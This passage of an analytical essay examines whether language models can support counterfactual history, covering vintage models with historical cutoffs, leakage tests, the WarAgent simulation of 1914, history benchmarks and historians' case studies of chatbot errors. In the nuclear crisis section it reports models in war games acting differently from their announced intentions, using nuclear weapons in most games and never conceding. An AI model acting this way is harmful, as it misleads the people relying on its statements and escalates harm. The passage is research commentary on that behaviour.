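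Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. Every answer in its example conversations could contain only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Other teams have built Ranke-4B, with versions whose training text ends at dates from 1913 to 1946, and GPT-1900, trained on text from before 1900.

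### Surprise at later events

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how much later events surprise the model. A language model gives a probability to each successive piece of a text, and multiplying these gives *P*, the probability of the whole text. The measure is

surprise = −log₂ *P* ÷ length of the text in bytes

A byte is about one letter of English. A 100-letter description that scores 1.0 has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while one that scores 1.2 has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, which is about a million times smaller.

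Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* history feature. The descriptions were harder for the model to predict when the events came after 1930. The difficulty rose most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For the vintage models, the difficulty began to rise around their cutoffs, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it stayed roughly flat.

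This is good evidence that the vintage models were trained on little text about later events. It does not measure how foreseeable those events were, because surprise also depends on vocabulary. A sentence about a television satellite would have high surprise for a model trained on text up to 1930, even if somebody had predicted the launch.

A direct question is easier to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answer expressed doubt that a second world war was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer also mentioned "smouldering animosities" and possible conflicts between China and Japan or Italy and Yugoslavia. Japan did invade Manchuria in September 1931, but the warning may be partly due to leakage. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that talkie has picked up some details of the Second World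 War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and it can also name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936. Even without leakage, a single answer is weak evidence of foresight. Asking for probabilities on a few hundred questions about the 1930s and calculating the Brier score would be more informative.

Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking vintage models to explain 1,744 of their events and give the year. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts answers with the right year and correct further information. The higher figure also includes answers with correct further information but without the right year.

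| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |

The leakage figures may understate how many later events leaked into the training text, because these models fail to recall most of the events they should have read about. TypewriterLM recalls only 20.3% of earlier events on the looser standard, so a recall of 0.6% for later ones could mean that about 3% of them leaked in (0.6 ÷ 20.3). The true share could be higher, since an event mentioned in one stray document is harder to recall than one covered in hundreds of books.

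Two of TypewriterLM's leaks concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to library records that date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes passed the date cutoff. The Czechoslovakia leak would matter a great deal in a test about 1914, because the country's founding implies that Austria-Hungary had broken up.

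### The limits of old text

Vintage models are weak partly because text from 1930 is on paper, and the software that transcribes scanned pages makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which a vintage model is not supposed to learn.

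To measure how training on old text affected their model's performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut its lead by about half, and the two models had similar scores on basic language and arithmetic.

The supply of text from 1930 is fixed, although much of what survives has not yet been used to train a model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model may still be too weak for counterfactual reasoning. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did little better than chance on CounterBench's formal puzzles when it was given no advice on method.

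The text also comes only from people whose work was printed, kept by a library and scanned. The Broadstreet blog post *History LLMs* adds that some languages dominate the digitised record. Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, all of it in English and much of it American. This is a serious gap for 1914, because the critical decisions were made in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg, and often recorded in papers that stayed secret until after the war. At best, TypewriterLM can suggest what a well-read English speaker might have expected, which may differ greatly from what the German general staff expected.

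### What looked likely and what would have happened

Suppose a researcher tells a model trained only on text up to 1913 that an assassin has killed Franz Ferdinand, and asks how likely a general war is within six months. In a separate conversation, the researcher says the archduke survived and asks again. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of how much the killing would have seemed to matter to an informed reader at the time.

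A model trained only on text from before the war could correct for hindsight. If it put the chance of war at 10% even after the assassination, that would be some evidence that the war did not look inevitable from the published record. Historians who follow Ferguson's rule could also use the model to search for alternatives that contemporaries considered, though they would still have to find those alternatives in the sources.

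But informed readers in 1913 could have been wrong about how governments would behave. A model trained only on text up to 1913 also lacks the evidence from the real July crisis that Pearl's abduction step requires. A modern model's training data includes this evidence, but it also includes the outcome. A researcher could put documents from July 1914 into the 1913 model's prompt, but hindsight could affect which ones they chose.

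A vintage model may be more useful for estimating how much hindsight affects other models. Zhang and Stadie's method for separating leakage from recency needs a clean model of similar ability, and talkie and its modern twin are a much closer match than talkie and GPT-6 would be. If the twin rated the Second World War as far more likely than talkie did, hindsight would be a plausible explanation, but differences in the style, subject and quality of their training text could also contribute.

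In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used talkie to study people living now. They asked 240 adults to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. Some participants then asked talkie questions and tried to predict its moral judgements, while others did the same with GPT-5.5. The talkie group initially rated the past 0.80 points higher than the present, but afterwards the gap was gone. In the GPT-5.5 group, the gap only fell from 0.61 to 0.54.

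The experiment shows that contact with a vintage model can change someone's view of the past, but not that the new view is more accurate. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating talkie's answers as what people in 1930 believed.

Yakura and colleagues also propose training two copies of a 1930 model further on text up to 1950, with the Second World War left out of one copy's text. Nearly everything written in those years refers to the war, so somebody would have to write the war-free text. They accept that neither copy would represent a possible history, and that no record exists to check the war-free one against. They would use the pair to study how people react to diverging histories. Using it to find out what would have happened would be circular, because whoever wrote the new text would have to decide what the 1940s were like without the war, and the model would learn that decision.

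### Removing a landmark book

Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026) describes a digital humanities scholar, under the pseudonym Andrew, who wants to know how literature would have developed if a landmark book had never existed. He first found that a model could write first chapters that resemble prize-nominated novels on a statistical measure of style and theme. But telling the model to write as if in 2005 or 2015 made little difference, and when he asked for the 1920s, its safety training suppressed the open racism common in print at the time.

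*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) tested such date instructions. GPT-5 wrote 1,200 chapters with an instruction to write as if in a particular year from 2005 to 2016, and 200 without one. On average, a dated and an undated chapter were about as similar (0.580) as two dated chapters (0.580) or two undated ones (0.581). Real prize-nominated novels also changed very little over those years, so GPT-5 may have had little change to imitate. The evidence from older styles is stronger. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its own prose fit the period. After further training on such prose, the model's output fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

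Wilkens reviews ways to remove a book's influence from a model. Editing the weights can change single facts, such as who wrote the book, but a style is spread too widely through the weights to be removed this way. "Unlearning" trains a finished model to forget. Researchers have used it to erase most signs of Harry Potter from a small model, but a later benchmark found no method that made a model behave as if it had never been trained on the material. The cleanest option is to train a new model without the book.

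Suppose Andrew did this with James Joyce's *Ulysses*, published in 1922. He would train one model on everything up to 1950 and another on the same text without *Ulysses*, then compare the fiction they wrote. The novel has roughly 350,000 tokens, about one part in 740,000 of a collection the size of talkie's. Removing it might change the models less than using a different random starting point would, so he would have to train several of each.

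Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. The second model would still be trained on reviews and parodies of *Ulysses* and on the novels of William Faulkner, who learned from it, so the comparison would understate Joyce's influence. Andrew could remove those works too, but he would first have to decide which ones owed something to Joyce, which is what he wants to find out. Without Joyce, Faulkner would presumably still have written novels, though different ones, so deleting Faulkner's work would overstate the influence. A model also learns from every passage in its training text, even those nobody read at the time, while Joyce's influence depended on which writers read him.

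A more modest experiment could be checked against real text. Andrew could train a model on text up to 1921, train one copy further on *Ulysses*, and measure how well each copy predicted the novels of the 1930s. If the copy trained on *Ulysses* predicted Faulkner better, he and Joyce would share features that earlier books lacked. Joyce's influence could explain this, but so could a change in the period that affected both men. The experiment would not show what Faulkner would have written if *Ulysses* had never existed.

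Data & Society distinguishes believable simulations from accurate ones. A chapter can be believable by itself, but before trusting a simulated decade of novels, a scholar would want to see the method reproduce the changes of a real decade.

### WarAgent and the outbreak of war

Researchers can also have a model play the people who made the decisions, without changing what it has read. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) simulated the start of the First World War with eight agents, each a language model playing a country. Each agent received a profile of its country's leadership, forces, resources, history, policy and public mood. In every round it could send messages, make or betray treaties, mobilise, or declare war. Another agent checked its moves for mistakes, such as accepting an alliance that nobody had offered. Hua and colleagues disguised the countries' names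 and changed some details to make the models less likely to repeat history from memory.

They tried GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, and only GPT-4 behaved sensibly. GPT-4 went to war in all seven runs that began with the assassination. Germany fought Russia in every run and France in five, but Britain in only one. In another departure from history, Britain and France once sided with Germany and Austria-Hungary. Hua and colleagues then changed the opening event:

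| Opening event | Runs | Runs with war |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination of the archduke | 7 | 7 |
| Fighting between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Dardanelles | 3 | 2 |
| Sinking of a British ship in a dispute with Germany | 3 | 1 |
| "Today is sunny, and nothing special happened" | 3 | 0 |

The sunny day scenario is the nearest equivalent to a world in which the archduke's car kept to its route. Every country mobilised, but none declared war. But three runs are very few. If the simulation's true chance of war were 63%, three peaceful runs in a row would still occur about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

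Hua and colleagues conclude that a major war was bound to come eventually, because minor incidents are inevitable. This argument has some merit. If each naval dispute had a one-in-three chance of starting a war, the chance that at least one of five would do so is 87%. But the calculation assumes that conditions stay the same from one crisis to the next, and Lebow's case for peace is that they would have changed by 1917.

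More runs would give a more precise estimate of the simulation's chance of war, but that chance depends heavily on the instructions. The agents declared war in the first round when the prompt encouraged aggressive action, but declared none in ten rounds when it advised caution. Yet cutting Germany's forces to a third and tripling France's made no clear difference to whether or when either country fought. If fear of Russia's growing army helped push Germany into war, changing the size of armies ought to affect the outcome of a 1914 simulation.

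Memory may also have affected the results. To test this, Hua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on 108 examples describing a 1914 without a world war. The model still produced a world war in the simulation, which they take as evidence that it was not relying on memory. This evidence is weak because the examples used real names and the simulation used disguised ones. GPT-3.5 also made senseless moves, such as having Britain declare war on France. When Hua and colleagues restored the real names and told the models to follow history, all three models had nearly every alliance right by the second round.

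Models may recognise a historical scenario even when its names are disguised. Wilkens cites research in which GPT-4o and another model worked out what experiment they were in 53% of the time. Hindsight may also have shaped which rivalries and grievances the country profiles include. Vintage models could play the roles without having read about 1914, but they are probably too weak. GPT-3.5 could not reliably work out that an enemy's enemy might be an ally, and in April 2026 talkie's makers were still working towards the level of GPT-3, an earlier model.

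Hua and colleagues compared the default runs with Wikipedia's account of what happened. GPT-4 scored 78 out of 100 for alliances and 55 for declarations of war. They also simulated the Second World War and China's Warring States period, but all three cases ended in war, so a simulation that always produced war would look accurate. A better test would include crises that ended peacefully, such as the one between Austria and Russia in the winter of 1912–13. If GPT-4's simulation of that crisis also ended in a general war, its seven wars in 1914 would be weak evidence of accuracy.

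### Nuclear crises, simulated and real

*From Script to Stage* (2025) simulates a counterfactual Cuban missile crisis in which the agent playing Kennedy is instructed to take a hard line throughout the thirteen days. The simulation ended in a limited conflict between American and Soviet forces, whereas the real crisis ended peacefully. This result is plausible, but it follows closely from that instruction. The paper also measures how similar the agents' decisions were to the real ones, but this cannot validate a counterfactual, because a correct answer might differ greatly from what happened.

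In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises between invented countries loosely based on the Cold War powers, so the models could not have memorized the outcome. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne varied the crisis across seven scenarios, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

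Deadlines seemed to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one, and it used nuclear weapons much more readily in those games. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a model's answer to a counterfactual question about a crisis could be very different depending on whether the prompt mentions a time limit.

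Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64% of its games. None chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The best real comparison is 1962, when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba and Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A simulation without concessions could not reproduce that ending. The games may have discouraged concessions, since each had a winner and a loser, but Payne also cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne considers such simulations useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. On this evidence, the models he tested would need a lot of correction before being used to estimate how close a past crisis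 came to war.

### Sixty students and a papal election

Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, has for years run a simulation of the papal election of 1492 with her students. About sixty of them spend three weeks playing cardinals, monarchs or minor officials, and each receives more than twenty pages on their character's goals, allies, enemies and resources. Palmer changes when some historical figures lived so that students who know the period cannot simply aim for the real result.

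In every run, the same powerful cardinals are the leading candidates, and one of them usually wins, though narrowly. War always follows, but the alliances vary. One year France and Spain may attack the Holy Roman Empire together, and the next England and Spain may join to keep France out of Italy. One class arranged marriages that seemed likely to unite the great powers in a lasting peace, until somebody assassinated a crown prince.

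Repeated runs give a more useful answer than a single alternative history. They suggest that someone in 1492 could have expected a war without knowing who would fight whom. In WarAgent's runs, war likewise always followed the assassination, but Britain's part in it varied.

An outcome can also recur because the designer built it into the simulation. Palmer set up the rivalries, and students given armies and enemies may be inclined to fight. But different people play the roles in her simulation each year, and their judgement and attitudes to risk vary. GPT-4 played every country in all seven WarAgent runs, so any bias it has towards war would appear in every run.

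Researchers could make simulations of 1914 more like Palmer's by giving the roles to different models and asking several historians to write the country profiles independently. They could run each version many times, with and without the assassination, and include crises that ended without war as a check. If war was common after the assassination and rare without it in nearly every version, the result would not depend on one model's tendencies or one historian's view of the causes. It could still be wrong if the profiles and the models all reflected the same mistaken assumption about how governments behaved in 1914.

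## What historians find when they test and criticise the models

Counterfactual history depends on historical facts. If a model is wrong about what Germany had promised Austria-Hungary, its account of the summer of 1914 without Franz Ferdinand's assassination will probably be wrong too, however careful its reasoning. Historians have tested models' factual accuracy with large sets of exam questions and with single documents that the historians know better than almost anyone.

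### Tests of historical knowledge

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on the Seshat Global History Databank, a collection of facts about past societies begun in 2011. The test covers about 600 societies, most of them between 4000 BC and AD 1850. Each question names a society and a characteristic, such as a writing system, and the model chooses between present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. "Inferred" means that direct evidence is thin but indirect evidence supports the answer.

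The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares the model gets right for each of the four answers:

balanced accuracy = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) ÷ 4

GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46%, though it had scored 95.8% on a standard test of high-school world history. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 33.6%. The score is an average across four types of question, each weighted equally, so a model that always chose "present" would score 25% however common that answer was.

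The format explains part of the drop. A model gets no credit for answering "present" when scholars only infer that a society had law courts, even if the society did have them, so the 46% understates how often GPT-4 Turbo was right about the underlying facts. The distinction between recorded and inferred facts still matters in a historical counterfactual, because the reader needs to know which assumptions rest on documents and which are a historian's best guess.

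*Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where several of the researchers work, reports that the models were most accurate on the period from 8000 to 3000 BC and least accurate after 1500. They did best on legal systems and social complexity, and worse on discrimination and social mobility. OpenAI's models did better than average on Latin America and the Caribbean, and Llama models did best on North America, but both were weaker on sub-Saharan Africa. Errors in the answer key cannot explain much of this pattern. Experts have yet to fully review 22,000 of the 36,000 data points, but Hauser and colleagues expect a review to change fewer than 5% of them.

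HistBench, a benchmark from 2025, is closer to a historian's daily work. It has 414 questions involving 29 ancient and modern languages, and many require reading a manuscript or an image. According to *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, GPT-4o answered 18.6% correctly, Grok 3 17.6% and DeepSeek-R1 15.0%. The researchers then gave GPT-4o tools for recognising text, translating, searching archives and examining images. This system, HistAgent, answered 28.5% correctly on the first attempt and 36.5% when allowed two. Since the underlying model was the same, many of GPT-4o's original failures probably came from being unable to find or read the source.

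These scores are too old to describe current models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, an online record of results on the Seshat questions, lists only seven older models. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey published in June 2026, reports that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models with other models on historical tasks. *Generative AI and History in 2025* describes historians whose understanding of AI was out of date after six or twelve months.

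Differences in scores between kinds of test may outlast the scores themselves. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that performance collapsed when the questions were unlikely to be in the training text, when they moved from Western to global history, or when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. He concludes that historical reasoning is beyond the leading models. The journal accepted his article in January 2026, so his conclusion cannot cover models released since.

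By Hutchinson's standards, a question about 1914 is easy in that few events in Western history have a larger literature, but hard in that the answer has to be an open-ended argument. Newer tests require such arguments. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), Gao, Wang and colleagues wrote 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, with an average of 27 marking requirements each, to test how models handle evidence as well as what they know. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) uses open-ended tasks from the Polish school-leaving exam and compares models with human candidates. Both tests cover events that happened, so the examiners know what a good answer should contain.

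### Failures that specialists caught

In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, describes what happened when she asked ChatGPT for the exact publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. The date affects how historians relate the book to the annexation of Austria that March and the pogrom that November.

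ChatGPT gave her four answers about the book, all equally confident. The first named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote it. After she corrected this, ChatGPT directed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, and she confirmed that the entry was real. In a later session, it answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it described a link as a scholarly resource, but the link led to a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr.

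Waddington has collected other failures from seven chatbots. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to a book by the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and invented a context to match. One chatbot described the figures on an antisemitic election poster as idealised "Aryans", although they were caricatures of Jewish politicians. Another began reading the record of Hitler's conference with his commanders on 23 November 1939, correctly identified it, then stopped and claimed it could not process the document. Someone asking a what-if question about the winter of 1939 could miss an important source this way and assume the problem was technical.

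Waddington argues that these failures are not bugs that companies will eventually fix, because they recur in chatbots from companies with very different policies. The recurrence suggests common causes, but it is little evidence of whether the failures are becoming rarer. She also reports that, over two and a half years, AI has helped her build archival databases in days instead of months and find Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known about.

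In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Jordan Sand (2026), who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, reports asking three chatbots what Setsuko S., a sixteen-year-old schoolgirl, wrote in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1944. The diary was unlikely to be in any model's training data, because her family printed it privately in 2019 and it is not online.

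DeepSeek answered that it knew of no such diary in the public record, but ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini Pro made Setsuko a typist on Saipan who watched the American fleet arrive and moved from pride to "profound disillusionment". Gemini's opening line, about life in a cave, came from a Japanese soldier's diary that popular accounts of the battle often quote.

The real Setsuko was working in an aircraft factory in the Japanese countryside. On 20 August she wrote about a newspaper report of civilians who had killed themselves on Saipan, and hoped to become no weaker than the women who had died. The invented diary got her location wrong and reversed her feelings. It replaced an unusual document with the story a modern reader would expect. A model could make the same mistake when it describes how people would have reacted to something that never happened.

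Sand now suspects that invention is fundamental to how chatbots work. DeepSeek's answer counts against this, because it contained no inventions. Sand's question also implied that the chatbot should have information about the diary. That is a fair test, because students ask questions in the same way, but asking whether the chatbot had any information about the diary might have produced fewer inventions.

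### Findings made with current models

Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University, had tried for years to identify the artist of a sketchbook at Yale. It records a journey from Montreal through the Great Lakes in 1808, and only three of its drawings are dated. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes giving the problem to GPT-6.2 Astra as a task he thought impossible. In 22 minutes the model named the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army.

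Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes the evidence. A Montreal fur trader's diary records that Chabot left for the interior on 6 June 1808, and the sketchbook has a drawing of the Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa, dated 8 June. Astra then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned Chabot's own travel diary, which survives on microfilm at Cleveland State University. Humphries ordered copies, and the handwriting and route matched the sketchbook. In the diary, Chabot wrote "I made a sketch" at Fort St Joseph on 18 June and described the view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

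Claude Fable 5.2 also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary. Its answer was correct, but without the diary Humphries would have had much less reason to believe it.

Some historians objected that identifying an artist is not typical of what they do. Humphries (2026) replies in *The Implications of Fast History* that he found two public historians in Ontario, Abe Zettek and Shawn Patterson, who had worked on the same sketchbook and identified Chabot two years earlier for a museum exhibit. Zettek later found the diary as well. They had published nothing, so the model is unlikely to have copied their answer, and their work independently supports it. Their work also shows that professional historians do work on such problems. However, it contradicts Humphries's earlier claim that a person would be unlikely to replicate what Astra did, although Astra was clearly faster.

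*AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) reports that the historian Benjamin Breen used GPT-6 Astra to identify, apparently for the first time, the French alchemical text behind a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. Astra also broke a German Enigma message from July 1941 that had resisted earlier attempts. The decisive clue seems to have been a note on the specialist Frode Weierud's website about radio messages newly found in a German archive. Weierud could not tell how the model had obtained the archive files it cited.

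Breen also asked Astra about *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee and his assistant Edward Kelley wrote down in an "angelic language". Astra concluded that it was almost entirely nonsense syllables, and that Kelley had repeated himself more after a certain date because he was getting lazy.

Some of these findings are more secure than others. Anyone who reads German can see that the Enigma message now makes sense, and a Latinist can compare Newton's passage with the French. Proving that a text contains no code is much harder, because a code that nobody has thought of might still fit. A program can count Kelley's repetitions, but attributing them to laziness is an interpretation. Historical counterfactuals are even harder to verify.

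### What a single case can establish

Humphries showed that a current model can carry out one kind of historical research from the first clue to the decisive document, and Waddington showed that chatbots can give a historian contradictory answers about the same diary. Each finding is a single case, which is enough to refute a claim that models never do such a thing but not to establish how often they do.

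A single success is weak evidence that a model's success rate is high, even if nobody selected the case. A model that could solve only 5% of puzzles like the sketchbook would still have a one-in-twenty chance of solving the first one a historian tried. In practice, people also choose what to publish, and a solved mystery or a neo-Nazi link makes a better story than a dull, correct answer from a chatbot.

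Historians could easily extend Sand's method to measure how often each model invents an answer. A hundred of them could each write one question about a document that is not online, and include some questions about documents that do not exist. They would fix the questions and the marking scheme before choosing the models. They could repeat the test a year later with new documents to see whether the rate had fallen.

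The existing cases are most useful for showing what can go wrong with counterfactuals. Waddington's conflicting answers are a reason to repeat a question in a new conversation, and Gemini's invented diary is a reason to look up any quotation that supports a what-if answer.

### Over-represented voices

Waddington compares training text to an archive. People decided what to write down, what to keep and what to digitise, and in her view those people were overwhelmingly Western and English-speaking. Sand similarly complains that chatbots rely on the most popular sources and lose minority voices.

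Some evidence beyond their own cases supports this. *Lost in Historical Time?* cites the HiBenchLLM benchmark, on which models did worse on history from outside the English-speaking world, including French history. *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage* (2024) tested ten models on historians' questions and also found that they handled French unevenly. HiST-LLM's results are more mixed. Accuracy was lower for sub-Saharan Africa, but differences between regions were fairly small, and the models did better on remote antiquity than on recent centuries, which have left far more text. However, the databank relies mostly on English-language scholarship, so it may miss some of the models' errors about other regions.

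The usual reply is that a user can give the model the neglected source, and this often works. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes using AI to transcribe twelve handwritten volumes of registers from the royal prison in colonial Havana. The model reads the nineteenth-century handwriting quickly and mostly accurately, although it was not designed for such records.

But models imposed a familiar story even when they were given the source. When Jesús Sanjurjo and his colleagues asked models to write short biographies of the prisoners, the results tended towards hardship, striving and redemption, whatever the prompt. The registers more often record reoffending, transfers, fever and release without comment. Counterfactuals leave more room for this narrative bias because there is no register to check the ending against.

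The literature on 1914 is also unbalanced because historians write far more about crises that led to war than about those that passed. Suppose two crises in ten end in war and have 100 books each, while the other eight have five each. Then 200 of the 240 books, or 83%, are about crises that ended in war, although only 20% of the crises did. A model doesn't necessarily judge risk by counting books, but text like this would make it much more familiar with how crises lead to war than with how they pass. A user can partly correct for this by asking about the Austro-Russian crisis of winter 1912–13, which passed without war between them, before asking about July 1914.

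### Disagreement among historians

In an earlier post, *The leading AI models are now good historians*, Breen described language models as finely tuned for finding the median viewpoint on an issue, and thought they were making his students' work more similar. A median answer to a historical counterfactual can leave out the most important information.

Suppose a historian who agrees with Lebow thinks the chance of a general war by 1917 without the assassination was 10%, and one who agrees with Levy thinks it was 80%. A model might answer 45%, the average. This is a defensible forecast, since averaging often helps, as it did in Bench to the Future 2, but it is a poor explanation because it leaves out what the answer depends on, which is how Germany would have reacted to Russia's growing army.

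This criticism is the easiest to answer. A user can ask for the main positions, the evidence for each and where they disagree. Most of the arguments are in print. The user still has to check that the model attributes them correctly, as Gemini's mistake about *Mein Kampf* shows.

Models also sometimes depart from the middle view. *Preserving Historical Truth* pairs factual and revisionist accounts of 500 contested events from 45 countries, and tests several medium-sized models on each event with 11 kinds of prompt. How often the models gave a revisionist account varied with the model, the country and the prompt. A leading question can therefore draw out a fringe position that a neutral one would not.

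### Gaps in the archives

Many people left no record of their own. Sanjurjo studies men such as Candelario Villafaña, a free Black tobacco grower in Cuba whom a court sentenced in 1836 to two hundred lashes and ten years in a North African prison. Men like him appear mainly in the ledgers of the state that punished them. Models trained on the surviving text, including vintage models, have no access to what such people thought.

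Historians have no access to what the archives leave out either, so the fair comparison is between how historians and models handle the gaps. Waddington accepts that AI inherits these gaps from the archives, but she objects that it reproduces them in fluent prose with no sign that anything is missing. In June 2025 she asked four leading models about effective forest management, and all four left out Indigenous practices, although mainstream research covers them well. A newer model did the same in March 2026. When she challenged the models, they supplied the missing material, so in this case the knowledge was in the training text and the models had failed to use it.

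AI can also reduce some gaps by connecting records that nobody had put together. *How the Smithsonian is using AI to connect artifacts from the American Revolution* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Smithsonian researchers used it to find a silversmith's newspaper advertisements, from around 1774, for a creamer similar to one in the institution's collection. The reference to Chabot's diary also already existed, in a thesis that anyone could read, but no search can recover a conversation that nobody wrote down.

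Sanjurjo's project deals with this by separating what the model read on the page from what it inferred, and attaching the evidence for each inference. He wants students to label their own claims as read, inferred or unknown. The same labels would suit a counterfactual. In an answer about Sarajevo, the planned route of the procession is read from the sources, the German government's fear of Russia is partly inferred, and what Vienna would have done in August if the archduke had lived is unknown.

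### Errors that only experts notice

Waddington caught all four problems with *Der Giftpilz* because she already knew the subject. She writes that the failures are "visible only to the people who least need the tool". If she is right, this is a serious objection to using models for counterfactuals, since most people who ask what-if questions are not specialists in the period.

Some of these problems can be caught without expertise. A careful student could have found the neo-Nazi preface by opening the link, and the contradiction about Goebbels by asking twice. Comparing chatbots would have raised doubts about Setsuko's diary, since DeepSeek did not recognise it. But all these checks take more time than most people spend on a chatbot's answer.

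Sanjurjo found that the transcription model's typical mistake was to leave something out, such as a note in the margin or the line recording a prisoner's death. Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, because a reader has to search the original page to notice that something is missing from the transcription. His team therefore has the model read each page twice, independently, and leaves important judgements to people.

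Asking several chatbots the same historical question won't expose an omission they all share. All four of Waddington's models left out Indigenous forestry, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the omission. Reading a text twice for marginal notes has the same limitation. If each reading misses 5% of the notes, and the misses are independent, both readings will miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. But if both miss the same faint notes, the second reading adds almost nothing.

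Even experts can check only part of a model's answer to a historical counterfactual. A specialist on 1914 will notice a wrong date, an impossible journey or premise drift. But Lebow and Levy, both experts, disagree about whether Germany would have attacked in 1916. When an expert approves of a model's conclusion, it may mean only that the conclusion matches the expert's own view.

### Problems with a checkable answer

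According to Breen, current models suit problems that experts have already identified, where the evidence is digitised and the solution can draw on skills such as reading many languages or writing code. He considers it most important that someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. He thinks this largely explains why reasoning models have advanced so much faster in mathematics than in the humanities.

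A check makes an unreliable source of ideas useful. Suppose each name a model proposes for an anonymous artist has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others. After 22 proposals, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

If a diary can confirm the right name, the historian can discard the rest and find the answer about 90% of the time. Without the diary, the historian can only pick one of the 22 names at random, which is right about 10% of the time. The model is equally good in both cases, so high success rates on checkable problems partly measure how good the check is.

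Companies can also use such checks during training to reward a model automatically when its proof or program works, but they cannot reward it for being right about a war that did not happen. Rewarding answers that human judges find convincing might teach the model to write plausible alternative histories instead of accurate ones.

The sketchbook also tested only part of the reasoning that a counterfactual requires. Astra worked backwards from drawings, dates and a trader's diary to the person who must have produced them, which resembles abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps. It did not have to change anything about 1808 and work out what would have followed. A model that is good at reconstructing what happened may have no special ability to predict what would have happened under different conditions.

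Some of the skill carries over, because parts of a counterfactual argument can be checked. Someone who claims that Austria-Hungary would have found another reason to attack Serbia in 1914 needs evidence that its leaders were already looking for one. A current model could search for that evidence in thousands of digitised letters and memoranda, written in several languages before 28 June, and a historian could then read the originals. Finding it would make the claim more credible, but historians would still have to judge whether the emperor would have approved an attack with his heir still alive.

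## Using such reasoning in decisions about AI strategy

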